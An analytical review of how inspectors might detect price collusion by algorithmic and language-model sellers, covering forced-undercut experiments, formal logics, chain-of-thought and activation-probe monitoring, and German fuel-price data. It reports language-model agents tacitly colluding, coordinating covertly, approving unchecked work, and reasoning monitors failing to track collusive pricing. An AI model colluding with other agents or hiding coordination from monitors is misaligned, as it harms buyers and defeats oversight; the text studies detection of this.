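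Lee also recorded what sellers did in the period after a rival first moved at least a cent below them:

| Model | Cut its price after an undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut its price after an undercut, periods 31–200 | Changed its price in any given period, periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| Claude | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 27% |

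Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini sellers left about four in five undercuts unanswered. They were more like the rigid pair, which always charged 5, than the retaliating pair. On this evidence, the specification "every undercut is answered" is false for the models that sustained the highest profits.

The last column complicates the comparison. GPT and DeepSeek sellers changed their prices so often that many of their cuts after an undercut may have been unrelated to it. Claude sellers rarely changed theirs, so cutting them after 18 per cent of undercuts is a more noticeable reaction. But these undercuts arose naturally and were probably most common in unsettled markets, where all sellers, including Claude sellers, changed their prices more often.

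A forced undercut would avoid this problem. The experimenter takes a prompt from a settled market and makes two versions of it. The first keeps the rival's latest price and the second lowers it. The second also has to change the agent's sales and profit for that period to reflect the sales lost to the undercut. The experimenter then asks the agent for a price many times with each version. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers is due to the undercut.

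Each answer takes one call to the model, whereas Keppo and colleagues needed two to three days of computing for a 1,000-period run. The experimenter can let the market continue from the altered period to see whether prices recover. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites research in which language-model agents cooperated in repeated games but rarely forgave, which would look more like grim trigger than tit-for-tat. It also notes that economists disagree about how to interpret responses to deviations, as they did over the Q-learners' price wars.

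### From prompts to a finite model

None of these pricing experiments checked a formal specification. Researchers have rarely applied strategic logics to language-model agents so far. A survey from August 2026 found that none of the multi-agent verification studies it included used ATL or ATL*. Work from June 2026 translates plain-language requirements into both logics, which could help an inspector write the formula, but the inspector would still need a model of the agents.

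The most direct model, with one state for each possible prompt, is finite but too large for any model checker. In Lee's experiment, the prompt listed four prices for each of 20 periods, and each price could be anything from 0 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01. That allows about 10^216 price histories, not counting the agent's notes.

The analyst therefore has to group histories. For two sellers, a state might record whether each seller's latest price is low, medium or high, whether anyone has undercut in the last five periods, and whether prices have settled. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 states. The last feature matters for Lee's agents because Gemini sellers responded to about half of all undercuts early on and about a fifth later.

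Any grouping may still combine histories to which the agent responds differently. If the agent lowers its price after one history in a group and keeps it high after another, the model has to allow both moves in the state that represents the group. If "every undercut is answered" is true in the model, it is also true of the agent, as long as the model includes every response the agent can give. If it is false in the model, the agent may really ignore undercuts, or the group may be too broad. The analyst can split the group and check again.

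### Random responses

A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, because it picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Lowering it would make the agent more predictable, but the inspector would then be testing a different seller from the one in the market. Lee could not have lowered the temperature for GPT-5 nano, which accepts only one value.

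AMC has no probabilities, so the analyst must decide which answers the model should allow. If it allows every answer that could occur, almost no guarantee about the agent will be true. If it leaves out rare answers, the result depends on what counts as rare.

The difference matters because unreliable punishment can still deter. Return to the two-price market, and suppose that seller 2 responds to each undercut with probability r by charging L forever, and otherwise continues to charge H. Undercutting does not pay if

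δ ≥ 1/(1 + r).

This is a case of a condition that Keppo and colleagues derive for sellers who detect an undercut only some of the time. If r = 1, seller 2 is using grim trigger and δ must be at least 1/2, as before. If r = 0.22, the rate at which settled Gemini sellers cut their prices after an undercut, δ must be at least 0.82. Many firms are that patient from one day to the next. The reward-and-punishment formula is still false for seller 2, because seller 2 may charge H after LH.

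rPATL, which handles probabilities and expected profits, suits these agents better, but the analyst then needs estimates of how often the agent gives each response.

### What a number of clean tests supports

Suppose an experimenter forces n undercuts and the agent answers all of them. If the agent really ignores a share ε of such undercuts, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − ε)^n. Values of ε that make this chance smaller than 5 per cent are hard to reconcile with the result. With 95 per cent confidence, the experimenter can therefore conclude that ε is at most

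1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n.

| Clean tests | Highest share of ignored undercuts consistent with them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

No number of clean tests brings the limit to zero, but the formula "every undercut is answered" allows no exceptions, ever. Even the weaker claim that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 undercuts in a row needs about 5,840 clean tests to support it. A single ignored undercut shows that the formula is false.

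A specification usually includes requirements for more than one state. Suppose it has one for each of the 36 states above, and the experimenter wants 95 per cent confidence that all 36 limits of 1 per cent hold together. A standard correction then raises the number of tests per state from 299 to 655, or 23,580 calls in total. This is manageable, since Lee's experiment used 176,000.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tested histories are typical of those the agent will meet. A thousand resets of one prompt measure how the agent responds to that prompt, but they give little evidence about other runs, which may have settled differently. In Lee's data, differences between runs accounted for 75 to 99 per cent of the variation in Δ, depending on which models were in the market. An experimenter with histories from only 20 runs has closer to 20 independent tests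 than to thousands, however often they reset each history.

### Deviations that nobody tried

Because there is no table to read, the evidence doesn't cover any undercut that hasn't been tested. If prices are in whole cents, a rival can cut from 1.80 to any of 80 lower prices without going below cost. Testing each one 299 times would take 23,920 calls from a single history. There are thousands of possible two-period plans.

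The experimenter can test a few sizes of undercut and assume that the agent treats similar ones alike, but an agent might follow a rule with a sharp threshold. Suppose it ignores any undercut smaller than ten cents and punishes larger ones. An experimenter who tries only 20-cent undercuts will see every one punished, while a real rival can stay five cents below the agent indefinitely without being punished. Small undercuts can matter, since DeepSeek's average price was six cents below Gemini's in Lee's mixed markets.

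Long deviations are harder to test. After a single forced undercut, the prompt still contains the notes the agent wrote. To test a history that the market has never reached, the experimenter must either play through it, letting the agent write new notes each period, or invent the notes. Invented notes can affect the agent's answer, as the sentences about price wars did.

### When the model or the prompt changes

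Changing a few words in the prompt can invalidate the tests, as the profit and volume prompts show. The analyst can keep the same formula but has to estimate the agent's responses again.

The company that provides the model may also change it without the inspector knowing. Lee collected the data in two batches on consecutive days, with identical settings. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, average Δ was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. This was the largest difference in 11 such comparisons and may be due to chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had altered a model overnight. Keppo and colleagues avoided this risk in their main experiments by running an open model on their own computers. An inspector could ask a firm to do the same, or to keep a fixed copy of the model and every prompt it used.

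## Reading the agents' reasoning and activations

Forced price cuts show only how a language-model seller responds to the cuts an experimenter tries. An inspector might learn how the seller would respond to other cuts by reading what it writes before it sets a price, or by examining the numbers its network computes while it processes the text.

### Comparing stated causes with inferred causes

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, asked whether a regulator could detect collusion from agents' written reasoning. In each run, they had two or three copies of the same model act as sellers for 300 rounds in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They tested nine models with two sellers and eight with three. Each agent had to reason step by step in writing before naming a price.

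For each two-seller run, Lee and Park built two graphs. The stated graph contains the causes that the agent wrote about. A separate language model listed the causal claims in the agent's reasoning, such as "my competitor's price affects my demand", and each claim that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds became a link in the graph. In a sample of 40 texts, 87 per cent of the claims the model listed were in the texts, and it found 93 per cent of the claims that were there.

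The behavioural graph contains links inferred from the record of prices, sales and profits, mainly by testing for Granger causality. One quantity Granger-causes a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. For example, the graph links seller 1 and seller 2 if seller 1's price yesterday helps to predict seller 2's price today, even after accounting for seller 2's earlier prices.

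Lee and Park then compared the two graphs' links among the agent's price, its rival's price, and the agent's sales and profit. The resulting score, structural faithfulness, is 1 if both graphs contain the same links in the same directions.

Lee and Park also compared the intentions in the agents' reasoning with their prices, because a link between two prices doesn't show whether an agent matches its rival or undercuts it. They classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral from its wording, and each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if above, and neutral if about the same. The intent gap is 0 if each category is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if the reasoning and the prices have no category in common.

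These are some of the two-seller results:

| Model | Reported Δ | Corrected Δ | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The correction is needed because Lee and Park used the wrong benchmark profits. They report 0.183 per seller at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but their demand function gives 0.223 and 0.337. On their scale, two sellers charging the Nash price would have a Δ of 0.30 instead of 0, and the highest possible Δ would be 1.16, which is also the highest Lee and Park recorded.

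Lee and Park's benchmarks for three sellers are about right. In those markets, Δ was 0.36 for Sonnet, 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Haiku. They conclude that a third seller weakened collusion for all three models, but after the correction this is clearly true only of Sonnet.

### What the faithfulness scores measure

GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness, yet it earned more than the Nash profit in at least three-quarters of rounds under each of Lee and Park's two prompts. They conclude that accurate reasoning and competitive pricing are separate matters. This is surely right and hardly needs an experiment, since a seller that wrote "I will charge 5 as long as my rival does, and 4 for ever if it undercuts me" could be describing its strategy perfectly while colluding.

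The scores are weaker evidence that GPT-5 described its strategy accurately. Four quantities form six pairs, and the demand function links the quantities in five of those pairs whatever strategy the agent follows, as it does a seller's profit and sales. Only the link between the two prices depends entirely on how the sellers behave. An agent can therefore score well by explaining how the market works. GPT-5's lead also depends on how often a claim must appear to count. If it must appear in a fifth of rounds, Qwen-2.5 14B scores slightly higher.

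Inferring causes from prices also can't distinguish punishment from competition. Costs are fixed in this simulation, so a link between two sellers' prices can't come from a shared change in costs. But two competing sellers who each played the best reply to the other's last price, with a little random variation, would also show links in both directions.

Finding no link is even harder to interpret. The retaliating pair's prices are 5, 5, 5, ..., so neither seller's past prices can improve predictions of the other's. The test would find no link, even though each seller's strategy depends on what the other does.

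This may explain Sonnet's low score. In one three-seller run, Sonnet agents wrote about both of their rivals, but only one of the six possible links appeared in their prices. Lee and Park count the other five as unfaithful reasoning. However, in the three-seller price path they present as typical of Sonnet, prices approached the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there, which left little variation to analyse. The agents may have been watching their rivals closely and had no reason to react. Forcing one seller to undercut the others could settle whether they were, and Lee and Park suggest testing agents with hypothetical competitor prices.

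The three-seller scores also don't fit their definition. GPT-5's reasoning covered every rival in all six runs, and its prices showed all six links in five of them. Those five runs should each score 1, for an average of at least 0.83, but the reported average is 0.59.

The intent gap has a different weakness because it does not measure the level of prices. Two sellers who both charge 5 every day are "neutral", and so are two who both charge the competitive price of 4. The gap also compares totals over the whole run, so an agent could write cooperatively while undercutting its rival for 150 rounds, then write competitively while pricing above its rival for the next 150, and have a gap of 0.

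### Can a reader of the reasoning detect collusion?

The full title of Lee and Park's paper states that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Their results don't establish this, because they did not test a monitor that reads the reasoning and flags collusion. They report no significant relationship between Δ and structural faithfulness across the nine models, with a rank correlation of −0.30. The scores they list give +0.50, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero with only nine models.

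Some of their results even support monitoring. The Claude models stated cooperative intentions when they priced cooperatively, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify this coordination from the reasoning alone. The six open-weight models never used cooperative language, and in markets with two sellers, each earned less than the Nash profit on average.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a more direct test, using a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same two-seller market. The researchers re-ran the market from each period to find which decisions most raised or lowered later profits. From these they derived a pattern of internal activity associated with collusive pricing. Adding this pattern to the network's computations, or subtracting it, as the agent reasoned moved average Δ between 0.01 and 0.78. Yet a language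 model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. None of the seven models tried as judges tracked the change.

This is good evidence that reasoning can look the same while prices differ greatly. But the researchers created the difference by intervening on the network, and an unaltered agent's reasoning may match its prices more closely. The reasoning also gave some sign of the difference. A measure of whether it favoured raising the price increased with the intervention, with a correlation of 0.77, although this was one of a dozen such correlations and may be a coincidence.

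### Probing activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results to give a score.

Rose and colleagues trained probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. Their training examples came from simulated committees of four agents working in areas such as medicine, finance and law. In half the runs, two members received secret instructions to steer the vote. One hospital committee, for example, had to choose which of two patients should receive a liver, and the two colluders argued for the patient with the weaker case to please a donor. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

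Under their definition, two or more agents collude if they have communicated, even just by observing each other's actions, and then all act in ways that an outside party labels harmful. Agents don't need fixed roles as colluders or victims, because roles can change during a game.

Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that an agent would have stopped acting harmfully if a particular communication had been removed. They leave out this causal condition because checking it requires re-running the agents, which a monitor can't always do. Without it, the definition covers even the rigid pair if an outside party labels a price of 5 harmful. The omitted condition is the one closest to Harrington's requirement that one firm's price today affect its rivals' prices tomorrow.

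### Combining the scores

A monitor has to decide whether anyone in a group is colluding without knowing who. Rose and colleagues tried five ways to combine information from the four agents:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest individual score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe combines Deception Split with the scores' average, range and variance.
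- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and applies a second classifier to all their activations together.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other.

Suppose the agents in one group score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, and those in another score 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 for both groups. Deception Split is 1.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second, so it is higher when two agents stand out than when only one does. Which method works best depends on how many agents collude and how much their activations change, and Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best in every case.

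They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One held-out task was a card game in which two of the four players coordinated covertly through ordinary conversation. For each of four open-weight models, the best method reached 0.99 or 1.00 on this task without any training on card games.

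Language models that read only the conversation did much worse without suitable examples. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 11 of 20 collusive games with no false alarms when given examples from the committee task, and caught all 20 when given examples of this kind of covert coordination.

The probe results are less impressive if an inspector has to choose a method in advance. On the same card game, the five methods' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 for one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Detection was also weaker on a set of workplace tasks such as code review, where the best method's average ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 across the four models. For Llama-3.1-70B, a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest runs caught only 38 per cent of collusive ones. With eight agents instead of four, the best average for Qwen3-32B on the workplace tasks fell from 0.88 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded.

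### Collusion without instructions

In all these tasks, the colluders had read an instruction to collude, so a probe might be detecting the instruction instead of the conduct. Rose and colleagues checked that a probe could not separate two random groups of honest agents. This helps to rule out general flaws in the data, but it doesn't show whether the probe is detecting the instruction, because none of the honest agents had read one.

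Collusion that nobody requested is a better test. Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents approve or reject each other's work, but a fault stops them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by approving the work anyway, and the agents put this into words in only two of those rounds. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment reached 0.64. The other three methods were no better than chance.

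These labels are doubtful. One agent approving unchecked work does not meet Rose and colleagues' definition, which requires a group of at least two. They also say that some agents may simply have used poor judgement. A second experiment without instructions gave AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in it did what the probes were meant to detect.

Tacit collusion between sellers is normally uninstructed, so these weaker results are more relevant. None of the tasks involved setting prices. An inspector would also need the activations of every seller's model. Rose and colleagues point out that a company can read the activations of open-weight agents it runs itself, and that a model provider can read those of its own models. But competing sellers may use different providers, and an inspector would then need all of them to cooperate.

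### Using this evidence in a specification

An analyst could add a probe's result to a game structure as a proposition, "flagged", which is true in states where the group's score exceeds a threshold. "The sellers are never flagged" would then be

νX.(¬flagged ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X).

In the logic, "flagged" is either true or false, so the analyst has to account for errors separately. Suppose 5 per cent of markets are collusive and the probe performs as it did for Llama on the workplace tasks. Among 1,000 markets, it would flag 19 of the 50 collusive ones and about 10 of the 950 honest ones. Roughly a third of the flags would be wrong, and the probe would miss 31 of the collusive markets.

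When a formula must hold forever, the probe's errors accumulate. If the probe wrongly flags an honest market on 1 per cent of days, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 300 days is about 95 per cent. Almost every honest market would eventually violate the formula. A probabilistic logic, such as rPATL, could instead limit how often flags may occur.

To evaluate the reward-and-punishment formula, an analyst needs to know what seller 2 would charge after an undercut. Even a perfect flag, computed while both prices are high, doesn't provide that. An inspector who can re-run the agents could train a more useful probe by forcing undercuts and labelling each agent by whether it retaliated. That probe would estimate one entry in the agent's strategy, but the inspector would still have to check it on agents and price cuts outside the training examples.

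Written reasoning can at least suggest what to test. If an agent writes that it ignores price cuts smaller than ten cents, the experimenter can force cuts of nine and eleven cents, which a standard set of tests might not include. The experimenter then adds the agent's responses to the model, whether or not they match what the agent wrote.

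## German petrol stations: prices without strategies

An outside investigator usually cannot inspect or re-run a petrol station's pricing software, but can see what the station charged. In Germany the price record is nearly complete, because since August 2013 stations have had to report every price change in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Federal Cartel Office. According to the Bundestag's *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, the purposes include making illegal price agreements easier to detect and helping drivers find the cheapest station. Apps and car navigation systems display the data, and each station's software can also use it to track rivals' prices.

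ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) describes prices that rise sharply and then fall gradually, a pattern that economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Before a new law took effect in 2026, there were seven or eight such cycles each day, and stations changed their prices more than 20 times. The record therefore contains many price cuts, unlike the run 5, 5, 5, ... from the first example. But the stations chose when to make these cuts, so an investigator cannot treat them like cuts that an experimenter forced.

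### Finding the software in the prices

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices from January 2016 to December 2018 to study how margins changed when stations adopted pricing software that learns from data. Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The margin is the retail price minus the wholesale price.

Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the four researchers, lists the markers they used:

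- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to changes in the crude oil price
- the response to local weather

For each marker, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behavior changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used three markers, which included the average size of price changes instead of the responses to oil and weather. It classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, so the estimate depends considerably on the choice of markers.

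Adopters may also have differed from other stations to begin with. A capable manager might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and used this prediction to estimate how adoption affected margins. The method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the brand's adoption affects a station's margin only by making the station more likely to adopt.

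That assumption would fail if a brand changed its pricing policy when it introduced the software. This could easily happen, because headquarters often control prices. According to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*, Hamburg's competition authority generally holds the companies, not the individual station operators, responsible for price-setting. The 2021 draft offers some reassurance, because it also predicted adoption from the local availability of fast internet, which cloud-based software needs, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

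### Where margins rose

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only for stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. If the software simply predicted demand or wholesale prices better, it should also have raised the margins of stations with no competitors.

The pattern stayed the same from one version of the study to the next, but the size of the effect did not. A 2020 draft, listed under Assad at Queen's University in Canada, gives lower figures for two-station markets than the later versions. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives another figure:

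| Version | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 9%, only for stations with competitors | 28%, two-station markets |
| 2021 draft | 9% | 38%, two-station markets |
| 2023 summary | 15% | almost 40%, two- or three-station markets |
| 2024 talk | not given | 30%, two- or three-station markets |

In the 2021 draft, the average price in two-station markets rose by 4 cents per litre when both stations adopted. When only one adopted, average prices and margins did not change. At stations with no competitors in their postcode, average prices did not change significantly, and the highest prices fell.

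### Had the software learned to collude?

In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues gave two further reasons for suspecting that the programs had learned tacit collusion. The first is that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted a program, which would make sense if the programs needed time to learn.

However, the learning would have to be much faster than in the Q-learning experiments. According to the Bundestag paper, stations changed prices an average of 22 times a day before the new law, which is only about 8,000 times a year. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at least 400,000 periods to learn. Commercial software may well learn faster, since its developers say that it trains on historical data before setting prices. Employees may also have spent the year learning how to use it.

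The second reason is that where both stations in a market had adopted the programs, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more or less likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers infer that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

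Part of this result may come from how adopters were identified. Speed of response to rivals was one of the markers, so stations that began responding faster were more likely to count as adopters. The difference between cuts and rises is harder to explain this way, because the marker covers both. But stations also match rivals' cuts in the falling part of an Edgeworth cycle, when they compete for customers.

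The comparison with monopolies leaves other explanations open too. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that among five major online retailers, those that updated prices faster appeared to use automated rules that depended on rivals' prices. In the 2021 draft's model, such rules can raise prices without collusion. A monopolist has no rival's price to respond to, so this mechanism, like collusion, would raise margins only where there was competition.

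Several stations may also have bought the same software. Clark and Ershov note that the supplier could coordinate these stations' prices if the software pooled their data, which would differ from separate programs learning to collude. The dataset does not record which software each station used.

Hammond and colleagues cite the 2020 figures and write that these "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude. There is strong evidence that competition weakened where all stations changed how they set prices, but weaker evidence that punishment was the cause. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies.

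### What a single run can decide

Some of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect data, because a record of prices is a single run. Run-time monitoring is the study of what one run can establish. A monitor is a program that reads a run one step at a time and may report that a specification is true or false. It cannot withdraw a verdict, so the verdict has to be correct for every system that could have produced the steps read so far.

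In 2017, Adrian Francalanza, Luca Aceto and Anna Ingólfsdóttir determined which fixed-point specifications a monitor can handle. They used Hennessy–Milner logic with recursion, a form of the ordinary mu-calculus in which each step of a system has a label. In this logic, [a]φ means that φ is true after every step labelled a that the system could take. ⟨a⟩φ means that the system could take some step labelled a after which φ is true. They identified two groups of formulas:

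- Formulas built from "true", "false", ∧, [a] and greatest fixed points. If a system violates one of these, at least one of its runs proves the violation.
- Formulas built from "true", "false", ∨, ⟨a⟩ and least fixed points. If a system satisfies one of these, at least one of its runs proves it.

They also proved that these groups are complete. Any formula whose violations a monitor can always detect on some run is equivalent to a formula in the first group, and any formula whose satisfactions a monitor can always detect on some run is equivalent to one in the second.

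A simple formula outside both groups is "seller 2 cannot charge H next, or seller 2 cannot charge L next". It means seller 2's next price is already settled. To refute it, an inspector would have to see that both prices were possible in the same situation, but a run contains only one of them. Waiting for the same prices to recur doesn't help, because the program's internal memory may have changed.

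The same reasoning applies to AMC. The operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○ covers every possible next state, as [a] covers every step labelled a. If A contains all the agents, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○ requires only one suitable next state, like ⟨a⟩. For coalitions in between, a run usually can't show whether the formula is true, because A needs a joint move that works against every reply and the run contains only one joint move and one reply.

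Consider "seller 1 can bring about high prices by itself" in the two-price market:

μY.(HH ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○Y)

Suppose the record starts at LL. If prices later reach HH, seller 2 may have raised its price for its own reasons, so this doesn't prove that seller 1 could force the change. If seller 1 charges H for a hundred periods and seller 2 stays at L, seller 2 might still have followed in the next period. The record therefore can neither confirm nor refute the formula. If we replace ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ with ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩, reaching HH confirms the new formula.

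A run can, however, refute the reward-and-punishment formula, because the formula uses only ∧, conditions on the latest prices, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○ and a greatest fixed point. As with forced undercuts, a single undercut that seller 2 ignores proves the formula false, but no number of answered undercuts proves it true. A price record can therefore rule out this kind of retaliation but cannot establish it. If nobody ever undercuts, the record cannot rule it out either, so sellers with different strategies can look identical.

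### A rule that prices alone can refute

Germany now has a pricing rule that suits a monitor well. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026) allows a station to raise its fuel prices only once a day, at noon. It may lower them at any time. Let each state represent one minute, let "rise" be true when the station has just raised its price, and let "noon" be true at 12:00. The rule is then

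νX.((rise → noon) ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X).

A single price increase at three in the afternoon proves the station has broken the rule. The inspector doesn't need to know the station's costs, its software or its reasons.

The Market Transparency Unit does this check and notifies the German state authorities of price changes that break the pattern. In an answer to the Bundestag, the government reported that these deviations made up less than 3 per cent of all price changes in the first month. Well over 90 per cent of the deviations fell between 11:30 and 12:30.

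Even here, a recorded violation may not have happened at the pump, because a monitor's results are only as reliable as the times that stations report. According to Radio Hamburg, the Federal Cartel Office told reporters that changes to till systems could also cause deviations. Hamburg's authority therefore examines each case before treating it as a breach, which can carry a fine of up to 100,000 euros.

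A rule that is easy to monitor may still do little for buyers. Stations can obey this one and charge high prices all day. In September 2026, when the upper house of parliament was discussing the rule's future, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for fall in fuel prices had not happened.

### When a seller deviates by accident

An inspector can learn more about sellers' strategies from a price record if something unrelated to their plans changes one seller's price. The closest substitute for a forced undercut is a mistake, such as an employee typing the wrong price. A software outage can have a similar effect, because it freezes one station's price while its rivals' prices move. A rise in one supplier's costs changes prices at the stations it serves and gives other stations no reason to change theirs except in response. If the wholesale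 price rises for everyone, all stations have a reason to change their prices, so the inspector learns much less about how they respond to each other.

To interpret a reaction, the inspector has to know how a competitive seller would have reacted. In the earlier market, a seller that charges p sells 12 − 2p + r units when its rival charges r. Both sellers charge 5 until seller 1 charges 4.80 by mistake, and the next day seller 2 charges 4. The best reply to 4.80 is (12 + 4.80)/4 = 4.20, so seller 2 cut its price by more than a competitive seller would have.

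An inspector has to estimate the number 12 in the demand function. If the true number were 11.2, a price of 4 would be exactly the best reply, but seller 2's earlier price of 5 would be a best reply to 5 only if the number were 15. To explain both prices as ordinary competition, the inspector would have to believe that demand fell by about a quarter just when seller 1 made its mistake. The inspector therefore does not need to know the exact level of demand, provided that demand and costs were stable at the time and the rest of the demand function is right.

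Accidental price cuts have other limits as evidence. Seller 2 may ignore a cut it recognises as a typing error, even though it would punish a deliberate one. Accidents are also rare, so an inspector will seldom see enough to estimate how reliably seller 2 responds.

The entry of a new competitor is harder to use, because the competitive price falls when another seller joins. An investigator who sees prices drop after entry has to work out how much of the drop would have happened even if the sellers had already been competing.

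Economists have also learned about collusion from changes in demand and from the collapse of known cartels. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that sellers who cannot see each other's prices may sustain collusion by starting a price war whenever their own sales fall sharply. A price war can start even if nobody has cheated, because weak demand also reduces sales. Porter had already applied this idea to an American railway cartel of the 1880s, which competed with ships on the Great Lakes. He separated price wars from ordinary changes in demand by using the months when the lakes were open to shipping and assumptions about the form of demand and costs. German stations can see their rivals' prices, so they have less need to infer cheating from their own sales.

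Clark and Jean-François Houde studied a gasoline cartel before and after it collapsed. Assad and colleagues point out that the margin increases they found in Germany are similar in size to the effects of coordination in such studies. This makes collusion more plausible, but another mechanism could produce an increase of the same size.

### Screening for suspicious patterns

A screen searches price records for patterns that are more common under collusion, to choose markets for closer investigation. Rosa Abrantes-Metz, Luke Froeb and colleagues developed one in 2006 by studying a bid-rigging conspiracy among sellers of frozen fish. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent and the standard deviation of prices rose by more than 200 per cent. They then searched Louisville, Kentucky, for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices and found none.

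The screen relies on the assumption that competitive prices would have moved more, usually because costs did. If costs are steady, competitive prices may be steady too. In the two-price market, for example, the prices of two sellers that always charge L never vary. The screen could also miss collusion in Germany, where stations changed their prices many times a day. A pair of stations could follow the same cycle at a higher average price without making their prices any steadier.

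The search for sudden changes in pricing behavior has a different weakness, because it needs data from before the change. If the stations in a new market used the software from their first day, their records would contain no such change, whatever the software had learned.

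## Auditing sellers from their data, and what the law asks

A screen uses only public prices. A regulator that can demand a seller's own records also learns how much it sold, and can estimate what it would have earned at other prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang base an audit on such records in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). They count a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable ones, given its rivals' prices. A colluding seller gives up immediate profit by holding its price above that level, and the audit estimates the amount it gives up.

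### Two kinds of regret

Let p_t be the price the seller charged in period t, and let u_t(p) be the profit it would have made in that period by charging p while its rivals charged what they did. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's record with the best single price:

max over p of the average of u_t(p) − u_t(p_t)

Calibrated regret compares it with the best replacement rule σ, which assigns a new price to each price that the seller used:

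max over σ of the average of u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)

A rule may replace every price with the same one, so calibrated regret is never smaller than best-in-hindsight regret.

In the two-price market, a seller earns 3 per period if both always charge H, and would have earned 5 by charging L against the same prices. Its regret is 2 per period. If both always charge L, it earns 1 and would have earned 0 by charging H, so its regret is 0. Both kinds of regret give these figures, whatever programs produced the prices:

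| Both sellers use | Market starts at | Reward-and-punishment formula at HH | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | HH | false | 2 |
| Grim trigger | HH | true | 2 |
| Grim trigger | LL | true | 0 |
| Always low | LL | false | 0 |

An auditor therefore cannot infer a seller's strategy from its regret, but can use high regret to detect sellers that always charge H. Harrington's definition of collusion excludes these sellers.

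Against grim trigger, a seller that cut its price would have earned 5 once and 1 per period after that, so the figure of 2 is not what it could have gained. Another measure, policy regret, takes the rivals' responses into account, and a patient seller facing grim trigger at HH has none. Hartline and colleagues reject policy regret because they want to catch sellers that keep their prices high for fear of retaliation.

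### Why one best price is not enough

The two kinds of regret differ when a seller knows something about its buyers. In an example from the same paper, two sellers each offer a good, and each buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both goods at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, as does seller 2. The competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55.

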